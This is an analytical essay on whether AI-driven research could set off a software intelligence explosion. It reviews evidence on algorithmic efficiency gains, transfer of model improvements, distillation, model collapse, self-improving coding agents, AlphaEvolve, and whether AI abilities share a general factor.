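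The agents were good at combining known methods, but they tended to keep adding components and rarely tried removing any. When Prime Intellect had them remove components one at a time, the best entry improved by about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record, because some of the components were slowing it down. Changes that each seem plausible can thus include some that hurt, so old components need testing as well as new ones. In a separate phase, when the company required every idea to be new, the agents could not improve on the baseline. Prime Intellect calls its results a lower bound, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better models than the ones the agents used.

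### How far the gains carry to larger models

Most speedrun gains seem to hold on moderately larger models. Gundlach's later analysis of the contest, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, found similar gains on models with 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, though the gains were slightly larger at the smaller size. A second track of the contest uses a model with about 350 million weights, and most of its progress came from adopting the first track's changes essentially all at once.

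Some of the speedrun's changes have been used elsewhere. Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented for the third record, was later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. In January 2026, Karpathy wrote that many of nanochat's recent improvements came from the speedrun (quoted in Willison 2026). He could then train a model that beat GPT-2 for about $73, whereas training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Cheaper hardware accounts for roughly a factor of 10 in that 600-fold fall.

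Other changes help only at one model size. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its changes are unlikely to scale. Karpathy's project tries to screen these out by requiring accepted changes to work across models of different depths, according to Mintlify. But even a model with 1.5 billion weights is tiny next to a frontier model, so these tests don't show whether a change would work at that scale.

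### Changes that failed to carry over

Replications of published work are much less encouraging. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tested more than forty proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that many brought no improvement. One explanation they considered was that a change may help only in the setting where its inventors tried it, or may depend on details that other implementations don't share.

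Davis Blalock and colleagues ran into a related problem in a 2020 review of pruning, which shrinks a trained network by deleting weights. They compared 81 papers and found no clear evidence that the methods had improved over ten years. Pruning may have progressed in that time, but the papers used so many different networks, datasets and measures that a researcher who wanted to build on the best method could not tell which one it was.

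Both results are old and come from small models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the transformer test with newer changes and models several times larger. They trained a standard transformer with 1.2 billion weights and 19 modified versions, all on the same text with the same settings, and scored them on twelve benchmarks. They also trained the standard version three times from different random starting points to measure how much the score varies by chance.

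Six changes raised the score by more than twice the chance variation, six lowered it by more than that, and seven made no clear difference. Running this many tests makes a few lucky results likely, and after correcting for that, only two improvements remained, both under one percentage point. One of the two failed at 3 billion weights, where training broke down in all three attempts. The changes that trained successfully at that size kept helping or hurting as before, but the helpful ones ranked in a different order.

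Three of the modified versions combined QK-Norm, which rescales the numbers that attention compares, with another change. QK-Norm alone raised the average score by 0.5 percentage points and Selective Attention alone raised it by 0.4, but the two together raised it by only 0.2. The other two combinations also scored below QK-Norm alone. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and one of the combinations scored highest at 3 billion weights, so the results are only weak evidence that the changes interfere with each other. But they give no sign that the gains add up.

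The choice of measure can also hide failures. One change to attention made Zhao and colleagues' model only 2.4% worse at predicting text but cut its benchmark score by 16 points. Speedrun entries are tested only on prediction, so a change that damages other abilities could in principle be accepted. But the replication did not tune the settings for each change, and some of the changes that failed might have worked with different settings.

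The speedrun and replication results are compatible because the two select changes differently. Speedrun contestants keep a change only after it has helped in the current code, and they can adjust other settings to suit it. The replications insert changes that helped elsewhere into a fixed design. Findings seem to accumulate when someone tests them in combination and discards most of them. That testing is also research work, and a simple count of discoveries leaves it out.

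### Where the efficiency gains came from

Over the long run, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level has fallen sharply, which suggests that at least some findings have added up. The best-known estimate is the eight-month doubling in efficiency that Eth and Davidson cite. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 230 past systems. The estimate amounts to a total gain of roughly 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. The transformer accounted for a factor of about seven, or nearly two years of progress, and the rest seems to have come from a steady stream of other improvements.

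That estimate assumes an improvement saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. As training compute (C) rises, a model's prediction error falls towards a floor that no model can beat. They found that the error above this floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers. The compute a transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with compute C therefore grows only as C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's grows as C^0.28, so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

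An innovation like this is scale-dependent, meaning its benefit grows with the amount of training compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77 times for 2017 training budgets and 352 times for 2023 budgets. They attribute another factor of 3.7 to Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Everything else they included multiplies the gain by only 2.6. The total gain they account for is 3,360 times, and the two scale-dependent innovations make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

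The same progress can look steady or nonexistent, depending on the baseline. Suppose researchers train a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which run only part of the network for each token, and use more compute for each model than for the last. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs appears to grow by about 63% a year, even if no one discovers anything new during those years. It doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts improves on them by a constant factor of two.

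The exact totals are uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the 2023 figures come from extending the fitted lines far beyond that size. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and about 36,000, even if the line still passes through one of the measured points. The mixture-of-experts assumption may also be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times, growing with compute. If those studies are right, scale-dependent innovations matter even more.

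Better training data are the other main candidate. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that remains after forecasters subtract the effect of compute. Epoch AI's newsletter takes a similar view. Its best guess is that software efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50, which would make a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models' designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Developers have meanwhile replaced raw web pages with heavily filtered text and text written by other models. In an early example of learning from another model, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

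Patel and Han's experiment supports the emphasis on data, since text improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and model recipes by only 3.7. But both figures come from small models, which may benefit more from careful filtering because they have less capacity to absorb low-quality text. Patel and Han also think efficiency understates what the recipes contributed, because many changes to model design kept very large training runs from failing and so made it possible to use more compute.

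The data and scale-dependence explanations can both be right. Epoch AI thinks both matter but isn't sure that the numbers add up. Data are probably the better explanation for recent gains that came without much growth in training compute.

### Many small findings on fixed compute

These readings lead to different expectations for an AI that makes many small discoveries with a fixed stock of chips. Under the steady-stream reading, more researchers find more improvements, and their gains multiply. A thousand improvements of 0.5% each would make training about 147 times as efficient.

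That number falls sharply if improvements stack only partially. In the experiment with four transformer changes, the measured gain was 22% of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale, or 78% if calculated from the individual training runs. If the same shares held for the thousand improvements, the total gain would be about 3 times in the first case and 50 times in the second. Nobody knows whether interactions among four changes are a guide to interactions among a thousand, so these totals only illustrate how much depends on those interactions, which researchers have barely measured.

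If most past gains came from scale-dependent innovations, holding compute fixed removes part of what drove progress. Had training budgets stayed at their 2017 level, the gain from the transformer would have stayed at 77 times. For a fixed budget of about 10¹⁸ operations, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gives an average gain of 1.58 times a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 2.1 times that Gundlach and colleagues estimate along the actual path of rising compute. Much of the 1.58-times gain comes from a single change, the switch to transformers.

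Small findings may contribute more than the ablations suggest. For 2019 to 2023, after that switch, Gundlach's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold at this scale, whereas the speedrun's history implies 6.77-fold. Some of the difference may come from tricks that work only in the contest, but according to the analysis, the experiments probably also missed some innovations.

An AI on fixed compute could still look for another innovation as important as the transformer. Its chips would be today's or later ones, far more powerful than those of 2017, so it would get the innovation's full benefit at that scale. But such an innovation could be hard to recognise in small experiments, because its advantage may be modest in a small model, and in principle it could even make a small model worse. *Karpathy agent portends AI final boss battle* reports that Karpathy proposes having agents tune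 small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This is a sensible way to collect small gains, but it could discard ideas that help mainly at large scale, which have mattered most.

Forethought argues that scale-dependence could also favour an explosion. If larger budgets make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, past progress at a fixed budget is a poor guide to progress at a much higher one. An explosion that began after years of further chip-building might yield many methods that are useless today. This is possible, but the argument relies on our ignorance of those methods, whereas the slower progress at fixed compute is at least estimated from past data. Epoch AI's newsletter concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than its author had thought, though it does not rule one out. The reason it gives is that existing estimates of r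 count gains from scaling up training as gains from research effort.

The data reading is more favourable to automated research, because an AI can filter a collection of text in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best, much as Karpathy's agent did with code. Patel and Han credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that many past data improvements look like this. They also note that most of the collections they tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and that selecting from a fixed archive can only improve the data so far. Further gains would need new material, such as text written by models or new tasks for reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but not stop it.

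### Findings that a new architecture makes obsolete

Even findings that add up may not stay useful. In the LSTM era, researchers worked out which optimisers suited LSTMs and how to apply dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Most of the best LSTMs used optimisers other than Adam, which became standard for transformers. Dropout helped when training text was scarce, but when Gundlach and colleagues trained a small LSTM on plentiful web text, the model did better without dropout. Researchers also designed many variants of the LSTM itself, and these changes have no obvious use in a transformer.

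The same thing happens on a smaller scale within the speedrun. One record got a 30% speed-up from an attention library that contestants later replaced with a faster one. They also replaced a calculation inside Muon with a more accurate version. Neither replacement erased the earlier progress. Contestants carried over the old library's feature that stops the model from mixing up separate documents, and the record time kept falling.

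Losing old findings matters little if the new design is good enough. If years of tuning had made LSTMs three times as efficient, it would still have been worth giving that up for a 77-fold gain. The larger problem may come earlier, when researchers compare a new design with a heavily tuned old one. Suppose a new architecture is twice as efficient as the current one when both are untuned. If thousands of small findings have made the current one three times as efficient, the new one will do worse in the first comparison. An AI that produced many small improvements to today's transformers would make it even harder for a new architecture to outperform them at first, though the AI could also tune the new architecture faster than people can.

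This problem affects training text less. A better-filtered collection works with any architecture that learns from text, and in Patel and Han's experiment most of the benefit of better data did not depend on the model recipe. If most past gains came from better data, more of them should survive the next change of architecture than if they came from adjustments to the transformer.

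## What one AI system passes on to the next

When developers train a new model from scratch, they start from random weights, so whatever existed only in the old model's weights does not carry over. The new model can therefore build only on progress that also exists in some other form.

### What developers can reuse

Developers can reuse training code, text collections, and the tasks and automatic checks for reinforcement learning when they build a new model. They can also train it on examples written by the old one. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models already create or curate training data for their successors. The tools, prompts and notes used with a model are files that can be kept, though a tool tuned for one model may work poorly with another.

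Weights carry over only if the new network has the same design or a closely related one. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki et al., 2022) copied layers from a trained transformer into the separate parts of a mixture-of-experts model, then continued training. A more radical change of design usually means training from scratch.

Training each new model from scratch has so far meant repeating fairly little computation relative to the new run, because training runs have grown so quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, so a year-old model took roughly a quarter of the compute its successor takes. In a software intelligence explosion, with no new chips, a run can't be much larger than the last unless it takes longer, so starting from scratch means repeating a run of about the same size. Better algorithms would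 shorten the repeated training, but a successor that kept the old weights could skip it.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and it can move abilities between networks of different designs. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. If the teacher gives a picture a 90% probability of being a dog, 9% a wolf and almost 0% a car, the student learns that this dog looks somewhat like a wolf, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone. With language models, developers often have the teacher write answers and train the student on the text instead.

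*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared distillation with learning the same skill directly. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach a large model to reason, then trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with the large model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the resulting model solved 47.0%. Once one model has found a good way to reason, others can apparently learn it with much less work.

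In that experiment, a stronger model passed the ability to a weaker one. An intelligence explosion needs successors that surpass their teachers, and a student that imitates its teacher perfectly only matches it. Developers can get further by having the teacher attempt each problem many times and training the student only on the correct answers. If a teacher solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, it has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts. A student trained on the correct answers may then solve similar problems on its first attempt. Checking the answers adds information that the teacher alone didn't provide, so this method works best for problems whose answers a program can verify.

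Passing on everything an old system could do is harder. Sunehag considers a replacement that must reproduce a fixed list of its predecessor's responses. If the responses have no pattern that allows a shorter description, the work of building the replacement grows in proportion to the length of the list, because each response has to be added separately. Skills that follow from a general method take much less work to transfer than thousands of unrelated facts and habits.

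### Catastrophic forgetting

Training the old weights further avoids starting over, but it can erase old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 by teaching a small network sums involving the number one, then sums involving two. As the network learned the second set, it lost the first, because both tasks used the same weights and training adjusted them to fit only the current examples.

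One remedy makes it costly to change the weights that old skills depend on. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), trained networks on a new task by minimising

L_new(θ) + (c/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is one of the network's weights, and θᵢ* is that weight's value after the old task. Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on the weight, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The network can change unimportant weights freely, but it has fewer of them as it learns more tasks. Developers can also mix old examples into the new training, which works well but uses compute to teach the model things it already knew.

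Research on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning without losing old skills, has made clear progress since 2025. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could previously answer. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, but by 11% when they updated a small, selected part of a built-in memory. The model learned the new facts equally well both ways. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on example answers, for the same gain on the new task. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it already sometimes gives, so its behaviour changes less.

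In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues used a model as its own teacher. The model gives better answers when its prompt includes a worked example, and they trained it to answer that way without the example. One model learned several skills in sequence this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. But the models in all these experiments were small, and the sequences of skills were short. An AI that improved itself for years would need to keep its skills through far more updates.

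Agents can also avoid the problem by keeping what they learn in files. A later model of any design can read these files immediately, but it has to find and read the right ones each time. Sunehag points out that this searching and reading limits what the model can achieve within a fixed budget.

### Model collapse

A successor trained on its predecessor's output inherits its mistakes as well as its skills. If each generation learns only from the one before, the errors build up, a problem called model collapse.

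When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear first. Suppose a model learns from a sample of 1,000 examples, and one rare case makes up a thousandth of the real data. The sample misses that case with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that reproduces the frequencies it saw will then never produce the case, and neither will any later model trained on its output. Other samples include the case two or three times and make it too common, so its average frequency across samples stays right, but only the losses are permanent. The chance that the case has vanished is about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten. A case that makes up half the data is very unlikely to vanish in that time.

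Real language models give every word some probability, so they lose rare cases less abruptly. They also add errors, since no network fits its training data perfectly. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a model with 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, had it write text to replace the original, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, rose from about 20 to 28 on the original text. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

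In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories, and also tested models that generate images and molecules. The models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the previous training data, but not when the output was added to the original data and kept from one generation to the next.

The mathematics is simple in the case of linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Call the error of the first model e. If new data replace the old, every round adds another e, so the error after n rounds is n × e. If data accumulate, the new batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds at most e/i². The error therefore stays below

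e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = e × π²/6 ≈ 1.64e

After ten rounds, the error is ten times the original in the first case and at most 1.55 times in the second.

Later work confirmed the contrast but made it less reassuring. Training on the whole accumulating collection takes more compute every round. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan and colleagues instead trained each generation on a fixed-size sample from the collection and found slow degradation, between the two extremes. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) showed that in a regression problem, even a small fixed share of model-written data can eventually stop larger training sets from helping. Keeping error bounded is enough to avoid collapse, but progress accumulates only if successors get better.

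One way to do that is to discard bad outputs before training on the rest. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that this can prevent the decline, even with an imperfect checker. Model-written text can also speed up ordinary pretraining. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) found that, when data was plentiful, a mixture of one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text could reach the same prediction error five to ten times faster than ordinary web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than ordinary web text.

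Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a closed self-improvement loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, and argues that such loops need varied input. The collapse experiments support this for fully closed loops. But developers keep their original data and use tests and proof checkers, which add information the model did not have, so the comparison fits their methods less well.

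### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some systems pass on improvements through code, without changing the weights. In 2007, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program called a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

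Their system starts with a coding agent, which is a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent reads logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement and edits its own code, but the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never changes. The researchers' program tests the new agent and adds it to an archive if the agent can still edit code. The program picks an agent from the archive to produce the next one, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring, though any agent can be picked. A run makes 80 new agents this way.

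The descendants accumulated useful changes. One made the agent check whether it had edited any source code, not just test files, and try again if it had not. Others let it edit part of a file without replacing the whole file, or make several attempts and choose the best.

On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. On a 50-task sample from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions:

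| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive of earlier versions mattered most. The winning SWE-bench agent descended from two agents that scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only the latest version could not undo a bad change.

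The row in which the original agent makes every modification is the most relevant to recursive improvement. Gains in that version tapered off early, so improved agents seem to have been better at making further improvements. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made the changes.

It is harder to decide whether this meets Sunehag's test for recursive gain, which requires less work per comparable step or a bigger step from the same resources. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each restricted run that Zhang and colleagues priced cost about $10,000. The cost per working agent was roughly $540 in the full system and $385 when the original agent made every change. But much of the money went on testing, at about $350 per 60 tasks, and the better agents also cost more to run, so these totals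 can't show whether finding an improvement took less work in round 70 than in round 10. The later agents clearly built on earlier ones and got further in the same number of attempts, but there is no evidence here that they did so at lower cost.

The fixed language model probably limits how far the agent can improve. On the same 200 tasks, the best open-source agent people had designed around Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51%, almost the same as the evolved agent. The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the original 19.0%. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with a different model, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues present both results as evidence that the gains generalise, but the second gain is very small.

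They also assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) found that an agent's own score often poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Its system instead chooses agents by the results of their whole line of descendants, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs that solve a particular problem. A person supplies a starting program and a function that scores it. AlphaEvolve then shows language models some of its earlier programs with their scores, asks for changes, runs the changed programs and stores the results for later rounds.

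Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs when applied recursively.

AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the Gemini models it runs on, but this feedback loop is weak. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would save no more than that. Halving the training time would take about 69 separate savings of 1%. Google Cloud describes a similarly small gain from better scheduling of work across data centres,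 which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Such savings are worth a lot of money because Google runs these systems constantly, but they barely change how fast AlphaEvolve can find the next improvement.

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of language-model samples, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions. Stronger language models may account for most of this drop, since Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performs better as the models it uses improve. But each AlphaEvolve sample comes from a larger model with a longer prompt, and testing one program can take around 100 hours of computing, so the total computing needed may have fallen less than the number of samples.

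Within one problem, later rounds build on earlier programs, but a new problem needs its own scoring function and starting program, and people do much of that work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. The general design has been easier to reuse. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system with a similar design, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

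### A proof and a method

In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can, when a smooth force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof within 88 hours of the first agents' launch, using about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison priced the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted at $15 million, at public rates for a weaker model. At those rates, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which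 is consistent with the executives' estimate.

Anyone can now use the theorem without repeating the search. A method helps further progress more, because it also reduces the work on other problems. The proof itself depended on a method developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which combines infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that reaches infinite speed, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains. They had applied it to several kinds of fluid equation, but the force it required was not smooth enough to settle the prize problem. OpenAI's agents relied heavily on this work, as did a separate team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.

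OpenAI's agents also built on one another's work. A group of nearly 100 first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without friction, and OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. It also collected useful ideas from different groups and passed them on. The earlier solution took about 5,000 agent-hours. Even with it, the Navier–Stokes work still took a lot of agent time, since 10,000 agents running for the full 88 hours would have used 880,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes was a much harder problem, so we can't tell much from this comparison about whether the agents had become more efficient.

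A correct proof can be nearly useless as a source of methods if nobody can follow it. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof he received from Alpöge, for a related problem, "the most horrendous I have ever read", although a computer had checked the result. Sunehag reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao had argued that a solution found by enormous computation out of public view would add almost nothing to mathematics. Early signs suggest that OpenAI's proof is more useful than that. One paper, posted the next day, used a language model to study the computer-checked version and prove a further result from it. Another explained part of the construction more clearly.

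OpenAI could train a future model on the agents' successful lines of reasoning as well as the finished proof, which might teach it to find similar proofs with less searching. To test this, researchers could give the old and new models a comparable unsolved problem and count the tokens each needs. Even a large saving would be hard to trace to the proof, because models improve for many other reasons at the same time. OpenAI's model was still in training during the search, and the company moved the agents to a newer version before they finished.

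## Whether AI abilities rise together or one domain at a time

Training on the reasoning behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof might also make a model better at finding bugs in code or planning experiments, or it might only help with similar proofs. Which of these happens depends on how AI abilities are related, and there are two competing views on that.

One general ability may lie behind everything an AI model does. If so, when developers raise it, the model improves at law, chemistry and programming together, even on tasks nobody trained it for. Alternatively, progress could reach new domains one by one, and developers would need separate data and effort for each. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these the "deep" and "contingent" worlds and gives a precedent for each. For the deep world, it cites early large language models, which learned only to predict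 ordinary web text yet outperformed systems built for particular language tasks. For the contingent world, it cites AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which was better than any human at Go but could do nothing else.

If AI's skills depend on one general ability, almost any advance makes AI better at AI research. If they improve one domain at a time, developers have to pay for each research skill separately, which would make an intelligence explosion more expensive.

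### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

This disagreement predates large language models. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, debated it on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights might take a machine from well below human intelligence to well above it. If so, one project could find a key insight and get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought intelligence was mostly content, meaning many separate pieces of knowledge and skill that someone has to build up bit by bit. He also expected rapid change, but spread across many AI systems of similar ability.

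Hanson's main evidence was research on innovation in general, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. He accepted that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, but saw no sign that AI was one of them.

Yudkowsky later offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. This version of AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, without studying human games or drawing on centuries of human knowledge about Go, and became stronger than the versions that had learned from human games. Hanson replied that one big advance shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the usual size of advances by much, just as one big earthquake doesn't change the estimate for earthquakes much, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

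Hanson also proposed a test using citations. If machine learning depended on a few big discoveries, its citations should be concentrated on unusually few papers. In most fields, the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape once each paper's count is divided by the field's average, and he expected machine learning to fit this pattern. He later noted that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field, not on the size of its advance, in which case every field would look alike.

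The debate combined two questions: how large discoveries are and how widely each one applies. AlphaGo Zero was a large advance, but it applied to a single game, so it supports Yudkowsky on the first question and gives him little support on the second. Language models partly support both sides. Their training method is simple and works for almost any subject, but they get most of their knowledge from trillions of words of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense.

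### Lambert's case for horizontal spread

Nathan Lambert, who trains openly available language models, argued for horizontal spread in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025). He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon makes AI research many times faster.

Scores on a new benchmark often rise sharply within months of its release. When recent benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, first came out, leading models scored about 0% to 5%, but newer models soon passed 20%. Lambert says that laboratories treat benchmarks as training goals, and that researchers work on one directly once they notice it has come within reach. Laboratories don't train on the test questions themselves, but they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks nearly identical. The jumps in scores are therefore weaker evidence of rapid general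 progress than they would be if benchmarks were surprise tests. AI's broad improvement comes from people working on many different tasks, and each new task costs more than the last.

*How to game the METR plot* makes a similar point about the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as how long a human expert takes on tasks that an AI completes half the time. *How to game the METR plot* notes that one important range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, and that public descriptions show many such tasks are cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems. A developer could raise its score by buying training data for exactly these skills. But developers also have commercial reasons to train on them, so a targeted gain could still be useful.

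Lambert accepts that training in one domain sometimes improves abilities in others. When his team trained the model Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples about following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that a laboratory couldn't pursue systematically. It could equally be evidence against his view, since the examples improved abilities they weren't meant to teach.

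Some of Lambert's predictions have not held up. He saw no sign that language models would follow AlphaGo and become far stronger than people in a narrow domain, and he expected no AI intelligent enough to transform a field. He also doubted that training models on familiar kinds of problem would lead them to make discoveries. About a year later, OpenAI's agents solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Lambert also predicted no obvious acceleration, which is hard to reconcile with METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

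His explanation of AlphaGo's success has held up better. He pointed out that the systems furthest ahead of humans had trained in closed worlds where success was easy to check. Mathematics resembles those worlds more than most work does, because a computer can check a formal proof. His argument therefore made a breakthrough more likely in mathematics than in most fields, though he did not expect the one that occurred there.

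### Finding a common factor in benchmark scores

If one general ability drives performance on every benchmark, models that do well on one should do well on the others. Researchers test this with principal component analysis. They start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and put every column on the same scale. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

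With two benchmarks, the first component explains (1 + c)/2 of the variation, where c is the size of the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.8 gives 90%, and no correlation gives 50%. The minimum is lower with more benchmarks. If all the weights are positive and of similar size, the first component is close to an average of the scores, and researchers usually interpret it as general ability.

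Psychologists have analysed human test scores in a similar way since 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation between people.

For language models, the share is often higher. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 pretrained models without post-training on benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The second mostly reflected mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming alone. Using these components, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from simple benchmarks and models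 weaker than GPT-3.5.

Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with newer benchmarks, and the first component explained about half the variation. The models and benchmarks were different, so the lower figure isn't evidence that abilities have become less correlated. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from similar entries, which could make the benchmarks look more closely related than they are.

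Models that scored high on the second component in Epoch AI's data tended to do well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The post calls this component "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component is only borderline significant, but Epoch AI takes it as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics.

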